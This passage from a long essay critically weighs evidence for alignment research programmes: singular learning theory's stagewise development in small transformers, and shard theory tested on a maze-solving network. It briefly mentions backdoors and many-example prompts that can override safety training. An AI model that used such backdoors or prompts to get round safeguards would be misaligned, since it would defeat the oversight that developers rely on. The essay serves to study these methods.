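They also listed ways the programme could fail. Transitions might be too rare, with a few large structures forming suddenly while the network learns almost everything else gradually, without any discrete marker. They might be so frequent, occurring almost constantly in some of the weights, that nobody could pick out the important ones. Many transitions might involve most of the network at once, leaving researchers with as much to interpret as before. Or the structures might be too isolated from one another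 to combine into an account of the finished network. They planned to spend six months on checks and then judge whether the programme was viable.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the case for safety was stronger than they had made it. He argued in a comment that a network changes slowly enough between transitions for an observer to extrapolate its behaviour. Extrapolation fails when the change is sudden, so he thought sudden changes were the ones to detect. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on alignment theory, called the programme one of the most interesting in the field but wasn't convinced that it should centre on phase transitions. She would have centred it on generalization, where Skalse had found SLT inadequate.

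### Estimating λ at a checkpoint

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They released a first version in early 2024. The larger transformer had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict the next token, or fragment of text. It had two layers of attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens to use. The smaller one had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression "in context". Each sequence paired inputs with outputs generated by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the network had to work out the rule from these pairs to predict the next output.

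Chen and colleagues could calculate λ for their polygons from the network's equations. Nobody can do that for a transformer, so Hoogland and colleagues used an estimator that Edmund Lau and others had developed. It starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. A sampler then changes the weights in small steps. Each step combines a move down the slope of the loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint and some random noise. The estimate compares the loss at the places the sampler visits with the loss at the checkpoint:

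estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of data points, and β is an inverse temperature. Lowering β lets the sampler move to settings with a higher loss.

A simple case shows why this works. Suppose the loss rises like c × w² as one weight w moves away from its best value. The sampler's average excess loss in that direction is 1/(2nβ) whatever the value of c, because a larger c keeps the sampler closer to the minimum. Multiplying by nβ gives ½, an ordinary direction's contribution to λ. A direction where the loss rises like w⁴ contributes ¼, and a perfectly flat one contributes nothing.

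The theory defines λ only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network partway through training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates, as long as the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough. They find this surprising and leave the explanation as an open problem.

The pull also affects the estimate when the loss rises very gently in some direction. The pull rather than the loss then keeps the sampler close, and the estimator counts that direction as almost flat. The estimate for the language model rose by only about 58 over training, whereas a regular model with 3 million parameters would have a λ of 1.5 million. That small rise may reflect enormous freedom in the network, or mostly the limits of a short, local search. Comparing estimates between checkpoints is safer than reading one as the true λ.

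Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages by smoothing the curve of estimates and looking for plateaus, where its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. They reasoned that a plateau is a pause during which the network stays near one kind of solution. The boundaries between stages depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithmic time scale and the threshold for "close to zero". Once someone has fixed these, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgment.

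### Ten stages

The procedure gave five stages for each network. In the table, LM stands for the language model and LR for the linear regression model.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated λ | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learned common longer sequences; began using position |
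| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed; in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned the best answer that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Specialized in typical inputs; many normalization weights fell to zero |
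| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same collapse spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No change identified |

The network learns the two halves of an induction circuit in stages LM3 and LM4. At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer records which token came just before. An induction head in the second layer uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, the network became better at completing the name "Dursley" when the name had already appeared in the text.

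This circuit took shape over three stages. The heads that would later form it began reading from and writing to the same internal directions near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed. This first change had no visible effect on the network's output.

In the late stages, the regression model kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on inputs much larger than those in its training data. Meanwhile, a large share of the weights in its normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues think this may explain part of the fall in λ. They explain the small fall in LM3 less fully, suggesting that it might come from interactions between heads.

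The researchers repeated the training four more times for each network, with different starting weights and data order. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five language models, although in three of them LM5 split into further stages. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5 with very little variation. The pattern is therefore not an accident of one run, at least for these two designs.

They also compared λ with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that researchers normally use to measure the loss's curvature. The steepest directions dominate statistics from the Hessian, and these statistics can't distinguish a flat direction from one in which the loss rises like w⁴. For the regression model, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue showed only one of the four boundaries. But the Hessian was a weak competitor, since two of the four are plainly visible in the loss curve, which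 takes no extra computation to record.

The first version of the paper included a better competitor, essential dynamics. It applies principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize many measurements with a few, to the changes in a network's outputs during training. The turning points it found lined up with most of the stage boundaries from λ. This agreement makes it more likely that the stages are real, but less likely that finding them requires SLT. The published version uses only λ to divide training into stages.

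### Testing a theory and testing an instrument

Almost any wavy curve levels off in places, so finding stages was a weak test unless the stages matched something else. Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries and then searched for changes in behaviour or structure that coincided with them, which carries the risk Mayo identified in the study of infant training. A stricter test would place the same number of boundaries at random and count how many matches the same search produced.

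They had some protection against this because the main landmarks were already known. Olsson and colleagues had described the induction circuit in 2022, in the same kind of two-layer network, along with measurements for detecting it. But for the same reason, researchers learned little new from the language model's stages. In 2024, a sceptic objected that anyone who wanted to know when the network became good at something could simply have tested it throughout training.

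Murfet replied that the experiments were mainly meant to validate a measuring tool. The group wanted to know whether they could estimate λ in larger networks and whether the estimates reflected something real, so they chose networks whose stages they could check by other means. This is a sensible way to test the tool, but if agreement with those stages is used as evidence that the estimates work, it can't also count as a surprising success for the theory behind them.

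He also said that the work validated SLT's fundamental claims about learning, which is harder to accept. Those claims concern how the whole Bayesian posterior moves between solutions as data accumulate. Chen and colleagues sampled that posterior in the toy model, but in the transformers, sampling covered only the region around the weights that gradient descent had already found.

The sceptic agreed that the work helped show that SLT has some grounding in reality, but said that almost any test for a large change in the language model would have detected its stages. LR4, in the regression model, is better evidence of the tool's usefulness, because the loss barely moved for almost 200,000 steps while the estimated λ fell by 44, and the Hessian did not reflect the change. Murfet pointed out that a researcher could measure thousands of things in a network and would have no prior reason to single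 out the normalization weights, but the fall in λ provided a reason to examine them.

### S-shaped curves without phase transitions

Before the transformer results came out, a commenter asked Murfet whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur outside toy networks. Many loss curves are S-shaped, with a plateau, a rapid drop and another plateau. But a curve can have that shape without any change in which solution has the lowest free energy. It can arise because a skill needs several components that are useless on their own.

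Suppose a network's loss is (1 − ab)², where a and b are the strengths of two such components. Gradient descent strengthens a at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a, so progress is slow while both are weak. If they start out equal, their product follows an S-shaped logistic curve. As the product grows from 0.0001 to 0.99, half the time passes before it reaches 0.1, and less than a third passes between 0.1 and 0.9. Similarly, an induction head gets little useful input until a previous-token head exists, and the commenter gave induction-like heads as an example.

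Murfet pointed to the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. He said that, with enough data, the only real obstacle to a Bayesian counterpart is the requirement that λ be higher after the change than before. Nobody is likely to prove that λ rises in a large network, but a researcher can estimate it before and after the change. Murfet thought that Bayesian transitions in non-toy networks were not yet established, though he was reasonably confident that they existed.

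The two accounts are compatible. The commenter guessed that simple multi-component examples would have Bayesian transitions too, and Murfet agreed that the S-curves in those examples were dynamical transitions. The disagreement is about which account is the better explanation. After the transformer paper appeared, a critic argued that the multi-component account explains all of the paper's results, makes stronger predictions and is easier to reason about.

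Later work has strengthened that side. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks that the models learned abruptly after a long plateau. The bottleneck was that the models were slow to learn the right attention patterns, which improved during the plateau while the loss stayed flat. Intervening directly on attention significantly changed the length of the plateau. Gopalani and Hu also found two side effects of the plateau, repetitive output and internal representations that become nearly parallel, early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly available language models. Hoogland and colleagues, by contrast, observed that λ and structure changed together but did not alter λ to see whether the structure would follow.

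Three of the ten stages are also hard to reconcile with Murfet's criterion. In LM3, LR3 and LR4, the loss and λ both fell, so both leading terms of the free energy are lower for the later network at every amount of data, and those terms never produce a crossing. A Bayesian transition is possible only if the constant terms favour the earlier network by enough, and nobody could determine those terms even for the toy model.

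Yet Murfet counts these stages as a success. He says he used the free energy formula in mid-2023 to predict stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while λ decreases. If two solutions have the same loss, the terms proportional to n cancel when their free energies are compared. The solution with the lower λ then has the lower free energy once log n is large enough to outweigh any disadvantage in its constant terms.

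This is the most interesting prediction in the case because it came before the experiment and goes against the expectation that networks only become more complicated as they learn. But it was not unique to SLT. Hoogland and colleagues noted that simplification late in training agrees with earlier research on grokking.

The fit is also uneven. LR3 and LR4 match well, with tiny changes in loss, but LM3 does not. The loss fell by 0.18 in only 2,000 steps during LM3, nearly twice as fast per step as in LM4.

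Giving SLT credit for both kinds of stage raises a further difficulty. When the loss falls, the leading terms can produce a Bayesian transition if λ rises, and the constants can produce one if λ falls. Training nearly always lowers the loss, so unless someone works out the constants in advance, the formula can fit a change in λ in either direction.

### Refinement or rescue

The paper's claim changed between versions. The post that accompanied the first version, *Stagewise development in neural networks*, said that in-context learning emerges in "discrete, interpretable developmental stages". *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, a 2024 workshop version by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, still described the stages as discrete. A later preprint was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The version published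 in 2025 replaced "Drives" in the title with "and". It called the stages "approximate", motivated the method by an "analogy" with Bayesian learning, and described the results as "preliminary evidence" of a link.

Timaeus, the research organization that Hoogland founded to pursue this work, was more confident in public. In a 2024 funding application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, it wrote that it had succeeded in establishing that developmental interpretability was viable. It acknowledged that larger models don't go through the same "sharp" transitions as small ones, but added that "the same theory applies to developmental stages".

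On a charitable reading, this is how research should go. In the 2023 post, the researchers called their ideas conjectures and promised to test them. The tests showed that change is more gradual in transformers than in the toy model, and the researchers said so. The result also doesn't quite match the failure they had described as transitions being too infrequent. That failure involved gradual change with no discrete marker, and the plateaus in λ are markers of a kind. Even in the toy model, the posterior moved from one polygon to another over a range of sample sizes. The paper's language also became more cautious with peer review, though keeping the stronger title would have been easier.

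The less charitable reading is that the theory predicted transitions, the experiment found something else, and the theory's proponents relabelled the result as a prediction. The free energy formula gives this reading some support. The larger the difference in λ between two solutions, the more abruptly the posterior should move between them. The following figures assume a million data points and ignore the constants. If λ rises by 1.5, as it did between the toy model's 5-gon and 6-gon, the odds go from 20 to 1 against the new solution to 20 to 1 in its favour as the data increase by about 37%. If λ rises by 8.6, as in LM4, the same shift takes an increase of about 6%. A single Bayesian transition in a larger network should therefore be sharper, but LM4 lasted as many steps as all the training before it.

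Either of two additions could reconcile the theory with gradual stages. First, each stage might consist of many small, overlapping transitions. The critic of the transformer paper expected this for the behaviours that matter most to safety, which he thought a network learns through a huge number of tiny changes. But this explanation comes close to the failure that Hoogland and colleagues called "too frequent". Murfet had suggested earlier that transitions vary in size and that researchers would find the big ones first, but conceded that all the ones relevant to alignment might be small and hard to study. Second, gradient descent might blur a transition that is sharp in the posterior. This explanation would require an account of gradient descent, which SLT doesn't yet have.

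Neither addition is absurd, and Lakatos would have allowed either if it led to a new prediction that came true. For now, the conjecture that most so-called phase transitions in training are genuine phase transitions has no direct support in transformers. Results from two small networks give fair support to the more modest claim that the estimated λ changes direction or pauses around the times when important structures form. The shift can reasonably be called a refinement of the measuring method, but as a defence of the 2023 conjecture it is closer to a rescue, because saying "the same theory applies" assumes a step that nobody has derived.

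The shift also affects the safety argument. Wentworth thought transitions mattered because outside observers can't extrapolate across a sudden change. If large networks develop gradually, observers have more warning and less need for a transition detector. A gradual change that barely affects the loss, like LR4, could still go unnoticed, but that is a different reason to want the tool. When asked in 2023 whether the tools could spot a transition before it happened, Murfet said that λ seemed to move earlier than performance in the toy model, but he didn't know whether it was early enough to catch a structure as it began to form.

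### Towards larger models

Several follow-up projects measured λ more narrowly. In work that Timaeus described in the 2024 application, George Wang and others estimated λ while varying the weights of only one attention head, or while measuring the loss on only one kind of text. In a language model with 3 million parameters, the heads became more different from one another during training, and these restricted estimates tracked how they diverged. Some induction heads specialized partly in computer code. For every head, the estimate based on a particular kind of data first rose and then fell.

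Murfet used this pattern to make a new prediction that a component should be harder to change by further training after the fall. A researcher could test this by retraining components before and after their peak, and the original stage-finding procedure doesn't guarantee the result. Confirming the prediction would make the move from transitions to stages look more like progress.

Liam Carroll, Hoogland and Murfet returned to linear regression. Their design was closer to that of the toy-model experiment because they compared two solutions they could identify. One was ridge regression, a simple, general method with a higher error on the training distribution. The other was more complex but fitted the particular dataset better. Over training, the transformer traded one off against the other, which the application presents as an example of how the free energy formula balances accuracy against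 simplicity.

By early 2025 the group reported that it could estimate λ for models with billions of parameters, about a thousand times the size of the language model in the stages paper. It hoped to use these estimates to distinguish models that had memorized a benchmark from models that had learned to solve it. That project never appeared as a paper, but some of its ideas went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which connects SLT with minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest description of it.

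Compression is a promising test of the theory. Murfet had described λ as a count of the bits needed to refine parameters that are almost right, so networks with a lower λ should tolerate having their weights stored less precisely. Researchers can measure this tolerance directly in a trained model, without deciding where one stage of training ends or whether gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning.

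The group has made less progress in using SLT to make a system safer. The 2024 application proposed building a detector for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) and studying how a long prompt full of examples can overcome a model's safety training. In August 2026 Hoogland reported that the group had done neither, partly because it had received only some of the money and partly because its priorities had changed. Someone else had detected backdoors with the Bayesian influence function, which is closely related to the restricted estimates of λ. The application also proposed work on training's tendency to find simple solutions. *Patterning* (2026) continues this work and is aimed at biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training.

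## Shard theory and the maze-solving network

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, is a verbal account of how rewards shape an agent's behaviour. Unlike singular learning theory, it does not rest on theorems, so anyone who wants a testable prediction from it has to supply more of the derivation. In early 2023 Turner led a team that tested the theory on a network that finds cheese in a maze, and he invited outsiders to forecast the results before he published them.

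### How reward builds shards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make it more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward. In *Shard Theory*, a series of essays that includes "Reward is not the optimization target", Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) argue that reward changes the network during training without necessarily becoming the agent's goal. The agent can end up with other habits and desires that reward helped to build. They therefore reject the natural conclusion that a trained agent will want as much reward as it can get.

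They call these learned influences on decisions "shards", and each is active only in some contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of a person whose friend smiles at them. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these episodes, the person has a friendship shard, which affects their decisions mostly in similar situations.

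Filan introduced his interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023) by asking whether superhuman AI will ruthlessly pursue one coherent goal or have a mishmash of desires that depend on context. If training tends to produce a single goal, a small error in it could be disastrous, because the agent would pursue that goal everywhere. If training produces many shards, developers might succeed in instilling some of the values they want. They might even learn to predict an agent's values from the record of what they rewarded. In his overview, also titled *Shard Theory* (2022), David Udell describes the programme as the study of this relationship between rewards and values.

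Fabien Roger, an early reader, compared shard theory to the set-up of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, in which one part of the network estimates how good a position is. Shard theory seemed to him to replace that part with a collection of shards, and he didn't think this predicted anything different from saying that the part is a neural network.

### From the theory to the maze

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network that Turner's team studied. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and chooses a move for a mouse, which always starts in the bottom-left corner. During training, the cheese appeared at random somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, and the mouse got a reward of 10 for reaching it. Training continued until the mouse found the cheese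 nearly every time. When Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to the top right instead of to the cheese. This is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a capable agent pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

Shard theory's core claim leads to predictions about such a network with few added assumptions. The rewarded moves in training were nearly always towards the top right, towards nearby cheese, or both, so training should have strengthened at least two influences, one towards the corner and one towards cheese. Each should be strongest in situations like those in which it earned reward, so the mouse should be more strongly drawn to cheese that is close to it or close to the corner.

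A sharper prediction requires a definition of "close". A path that winds around walls can be long even when the cheese is a few squares away in a straight line, and the theory doesn't determine which distance matters. Turner's team assumed that a network that receives the maze as an image would respond to distance in the image, so they predicted that straight-line distance would matter even between mazes with equally long paths.

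That prediction could distinguish shard theory from one rival. A textbook reinforcement learner discounts rewards that take longer to reach, so its behaviour should depend on how many steps away the cheese is, not on the straight-line distance. According to Turner's team, the only behavioural experiment Turner proposed before the project began was a check for this effect.

### The mouse at the fork

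In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (March 2023), Turner, Mini and colleagues studied the mouse's choices at decision squares, where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of the mazes they had set aside for testing. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several quantities, to predict from four distances whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time.

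Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, reanalysed the data a month later in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023), after a reader, Dan Braun, warned that the distances were correlated with one another. When two predictors are highly correlated, a regression can split the effect between them arbitrarily and even get its direction wrong. Grietzer used the 5,239 mazes out of 10,000 that had a decision square. He tested each distance alone as a predictor, then checked which effects kept their direction as he added and removed other distances.

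| Distance | Effect in March: the greater the distance, the… | After the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | less likely the mouse gets the cheese | Confident |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | less likely | Confident |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | less likely | Weak evidence |
| Decision square to corner, straight line | more likely | Discarded as an artifact |

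The team had expected the last effect to go the other way, since a fork far from the corner is less like the situations where the mouse had earned its reward. They had suspected an artifact from the start, and the reanalysis supported that suspicion, because the distance from the fork to the corner, used alone, predicted worse than always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese. A reader pointed out that the direction they first found also made sense, since a mouse reluctant to walk far for cheese should also be reluctant to walk far to the corner.

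The reanalysis cast more doubt on the effect of straight-line distance between the fork and the cheese, which the team had predicted and which was supposed to count against the textbook learner. This distance had a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps, and removing it from the regression reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, removing it did not reduce accuracy. Turner said he would no longer have made the effect a headline result. The team's October paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), again featured it prominently and added evidence that the findings mostly held across more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese regions.

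The two well-supported effects don't rule out an agent with a fixed goal. Grietzer himself described one that gets more value each turn the closer it is to the corner, and a fixed bonus for sharing a square with the cheese. This agent discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. Grietzer was somewhat sceptical that such a model would fit the data in a detailed comparison, but thought it deserved a fair chance.

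The team also admitted that expecting a cheese goal and a corner goal had biased it. When the mouse went to neither place, the researchers treated the maze as an exception. They accepted only shortly before publishing that these two goals don't fully describe the mouse's behaviour. In 2024 a participant in an AI safety course put the same mouse in a maze without walls or cheese. It headed clearly for the top right only when it was near an edge or another corner, and in the middle its direction looked arbitrary. When cheese was present, it changed the mouse's behaviour mainly nearby. This fits the idea of a context-dependent influence, but the corner shard looks more like a loose collection of habits than a goal.

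### One activation out of 32,768

The team then tried to control the mouse by changing the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a decision. A layer about halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, divided into 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. In eleven of these channels, the positive activations moved with the cheese.

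Turner guessed that moving the positive values would move the mouse. When the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They did not retrain the network, though they had tuned the size of the change by hand on one maze.

The edit worked reliably for targets in the upper right and less well elsewhere. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, Turner estimated off the cuff that editing about eleven activations would succeed half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right. Mini and colleagues later measured the average probability per step that the mouse stays on the direct path to its target. In 13×13 mazes, it was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with edits to all eleven channels. At a constant 0.695 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without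 a wrong move less than 3% of the time. However, the average mixes easy and hard targets, and a mouse can recover from a wrong move. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must have other cheese-seeking circuits that the team had not found.

The researchers also tested whether the eleven channels carry only the cheese's position by replacing the channels' activations with ones from a different maze. If so, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In March they measured the average change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves over 30 mazes. It was 0.88% when the positions matched and 1.26% when they didn't, and Turner thought this difference was smaller than it should have been. In the October paper they instead counted how often the swap changed the most likely move at a decision square. This gave a much clearer difference,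 with changes in 11% of cases when the positions matched and 40% when they didn't. The second measure is reasonable, since most squares offer no real choice, but the researchers adopted it after the first had given a weak result.

In another experiment, the team recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the mouse moved around, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. Grietzer suspected that subtracting it partly stopped the network from detecting cheese at that location. If so, a vector from one maze should also work in another maze with cheese in the same place. The team tried this and it worked, but it usually failed when the cheese was somewhere else.

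One reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only record where the mouse believes the cheese to be. Turner replied that any motivation must be made of parts that aren't themselves motivations, and that he counted such a belief as part of the cheese-seeking motivation. That may be a sensible use of the word, but it weakens the edits as a test of shard theory, because an agent with one fixed goal of getting cheese would also go to the wrong place if someone moved the cheese on its internal map. The better evidence against a single goal is that the mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

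### Grading the questionnaire

At the start of March 2023, about ten days before the results came out, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, published a list of questions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. The team had already finished the first phase of its experiments. Each member had recorded predictions during the project to guard against hindsight bias, but the post contained only the questions. Turner promised to publish the team's answers later, in a retrospective. The only forecasts publicly dated before the results are therefore those that outsiders posted in the comments.

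| Question | Outsiders' forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The team will conclude that there are at least two sub-policies, one roughly for cheese and one for the corner | 60%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 85% | Yes, in the team's judgment |
| The agent has several contextually activated goals, not one objective or "something else weirder" | 15%, 20%, 60% | Yes, in the team's judgment |
| Some influence on decisions is stored in an obviously interpretable way | 50%, 65%, 90%, 90% | Yes |
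| With other factors held equal, the mouse is likelier to take cheese that is nearer the fork in a straight line | 70% | Weakly supported |
| The same for cheese that is nearer the corner in a straight line | 90% | Yes |
| Easily sending the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes is "not possible" | 7%, 15%, 20%, 75% | Unclear |

Outsiders expected most of what the team found. One wrote that two sub-policies seemed like "what must obviously be going on", and guessed that straight-line distance would matter more than distance along the path. Langosco and colleagues had already shown that mice like this one sometimes go to the corner, and Turner had watched videos of the mice before considering any experiments. Everyone involved therefore partly knew the main behavioural finding already.

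Several other questions have no published answer. Turner said he had included some so that readers couldn't work out from the list what the team had discovered, and that the team didn't have answers to all of them.

### An outsider's forecast as a baseline

Suppose shard theory gives the finding of two sub-policies a 90% probability, and that the 65% forecast is the probability of that finding if the theory is false. The Bayes factor is then 0.90/0.65, or about 1.4. Someone who gave shard theory a 20% chance beforehand should raise that to about 26%.

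This is only an approximation, because the forecaster was not asked to assume that shard theory is false. The 65% therefore averages over the cases where the theory is true and where it is false. If the forecaster also gave the theory a 20% chance, and agreed that it made the finding 90% probable, then the probability of the finding if the theory is false was (0.65 − 0.2 × 0.9)/0.8, or about 59%. The Bayes factor rises to 1.5 and the final probability to 28%. The correction is larger for a forecaster who gives the theory a higher probability. Someone who gave it a 50% chance, and still forecast 65%, must have given the finding only a 40% probability if the theory is false, for a Bayes factor of 2.25.

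The person who gave 65% had also talked with the team about its results, and tried to answer as if they hadn't. If the conversation did influence the forecast, it probably pushed it towards the true answer and made the result look less surprising than it was. This seems not to have mattered much, since the other four forecasts ranged from 60% to 85%.

A bigger problem is that forecasters were asked what the team would conclude, and a team that believes in shards is likely to conclude that it has found some. One forecaster declined to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want". Part of the 65% may therefore reflect an opinion about the researchers rather than the network.

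The question about contextually activated goals is closer to shard theory's core claim, and outsiders found that outcome less likely, with three forecasts averaging 32%. If the outcome has a 90% probability under shard theory, the Bayes factor is about 2.8, and a 20% prior rises to about 42%. But the questionnaire doesn't distinguish several contextual goals from "something else weirder", to which one forecaster gave 99%. The team found that the mouse's behaviour was richer than two goals would explain, which could count as either. Another forecaster gave 80% to a single objective and 85% to two sub-policies, so people probably understood the terms differently.

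### Did the theory predict the edits?

Forecasters disagreed most about whether the team could steer the mouse by hand. The one who had spoken with the team gave 75% to "not possible", doubting that an edit could work in so many mazes and for such specific places. Another gave 7% to "not possible" and 35% to success by changing at most 0.01% of the activations. That layer has 32,768 activations, so one is 0.003% of the total and eleven are 0.03%.

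The experiment is either good evidence for shard theory or almost none, depending on which forecaster's estimate is used as the baseline. Suppose the edits count as a success, and success had a 90% probability if shard theory is true. Using the first forecaster's estimate, success had a 25% probability if the theory is false, and a 20% prior in shard theory rises to 47%. Using the second's, that probability is 93%, and the prior falls very slightly.

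Both suppositions are questionable. The questionnaire didn't say how wide "a range" of destinations had to be or how often the mouse had to arrive. The edits meet this condition if it is read generously, but not if the mouse has to reach the bottom right. Another commenter set a clearer threshold, predicting with 75% confidence that the team would be unable to steer the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. By Turner's rough estimates, this prediction was wrong for the top left but correct for the bottom right.

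There is also no public record of anyone using shard theory to predict that the edits would probably work. Turner believes that shards consist of smaller circuits that researchers can manipulate separately. This makes editing more plausible, but it does not imply that changing one number will be enough. That depends on how a convolutional network stores positions and whether the later layers still work properly when given an altered value. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that the edits might have failed. If the network had used the cheese to locate the top-right corner, false cheese could have ruined its ability to navigate. Turner also tried the edit before recording a prediction, which the post attributes to "a fit of passion".

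A commenter on the questionnaire had suggested that the team write down what it expected if a particular assumption held and what it expected if the assumption failed. Otherwise, the commenter warned, people have a lot of freedom to explain away a wrong prediction and keep the assumptions they are most attached to.

### Was the network too weak?

A reader of the reanalysis argued that the network was too weak to show whether smarter agents would have shards. The reader expected that as agents improve, "it is trying to get the cheese" would become a simpler and more accurate description of what they do, and the mistakes that made this mouse interesting would disappear.

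Turner replied that the network was strong for its task. It got the cheese nearly every time in training, and a version with a quarter as many channels per layer learned to do the same, so the larger one had more capacity than it needed. Even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region, which covers many mazes entirely, sometimes went to the corner. Mini had retrained networks with the same design and seen similar behaviour. Turner also doubted that anyone would have called the network too weak before seeing the results.

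These are good answers to the objection that the network was badly trained. But the reader had also asked whether a different network could learn an explicit search algorithm, which would look more like the pursuit of a single goal. Turner thought this was nearly impossible without changing the architecture considerably, because deep convolutional networks represent search very awkwardly. If he was right, the network was unlikely to behave like a planner whether or not shard theory is true in general, so the fact that it didn't is weak evidence about architectures that can plan.

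Turner and the reader discussed a better test, training DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that builds a model of its environment, on the same task. The reader would have bet at even odds that it would get the cheese more than 90% of the time in the test mazes. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by a rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. He also said the result wouldn't matter much for shard theory as applied to language models, so even this test could test only part of the theory.

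The reader then described a network trained with cheese in either the top right or the bottom right, and asked what shard theory predicted when the network missed the cheese. Turner wasn't sure whether the network would learn one general tendency to go right or a separate shard for each corner, though he leaned towards the first. A theory about how rewards produce values should eventually settle such questions, but in 2023 Turner, who co-founded the theory, had to rely on intuition.

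### Credit for the theory

Turner claimed that the maze work gave "strong mechanistic and behavioral evidence for the shard theory perspective". He argued against the view that training selects for whatever goal earns the most reward. The network learned to go to the top-right region, although that goal doesn't earn the most reward even in training, because the mouse still has to find the cheese when it gets there. He concluded that this falsified the most confident versions of the view. Another commenter asked whether anyone held those versions, since on that view training would nearly always select a network that simply memorized its training data.

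He was more careful when someone asked what the experiments had to do with shard theory at all. He said he would not have tried the project or its interventions without the theory, and felt that using it had helped him find the facts faster. But he had not yet worked out how much credit the theory deserved, and thought he would need to review the predictions and reasoning he had recorded in advance.

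The promised retrospective seems never to have appeared. The March post repeated the promise, but the main text of the October paper doesn't mention the forecasts. Without the team's answers, outsiders can't tell how often shard theory led its proponents to expect something that other people did not. No comparable test of the theory seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026.

The editing method has had more success than the theory. In the March post, Turner listed his confidence that researchers could change a language model's values by adding vectors to its activations. He had started at 60%, dropped to 35% after some other vectors failed on the maze network, and risen to 65% two days before publication. That May, Turner and others steered GPT-2-XL in this way. After Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot with an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge amplified,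 Turner claimed credit on the post for his foresight, citing the original 60%. He had published that forecast in advance, and it came true. But according to the post, earlier work on a "truth vector" inspired the cheese vector, so the cheese vector's success supports Turner's judgment about experiments more than it supports shard theory.

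## Convergent representations and the natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts a learning system will acquire, regardless of how it learns. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides it into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation, because noise wipes out the other details. The second, convergence, is that a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries. The third, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, such as trees and cars.

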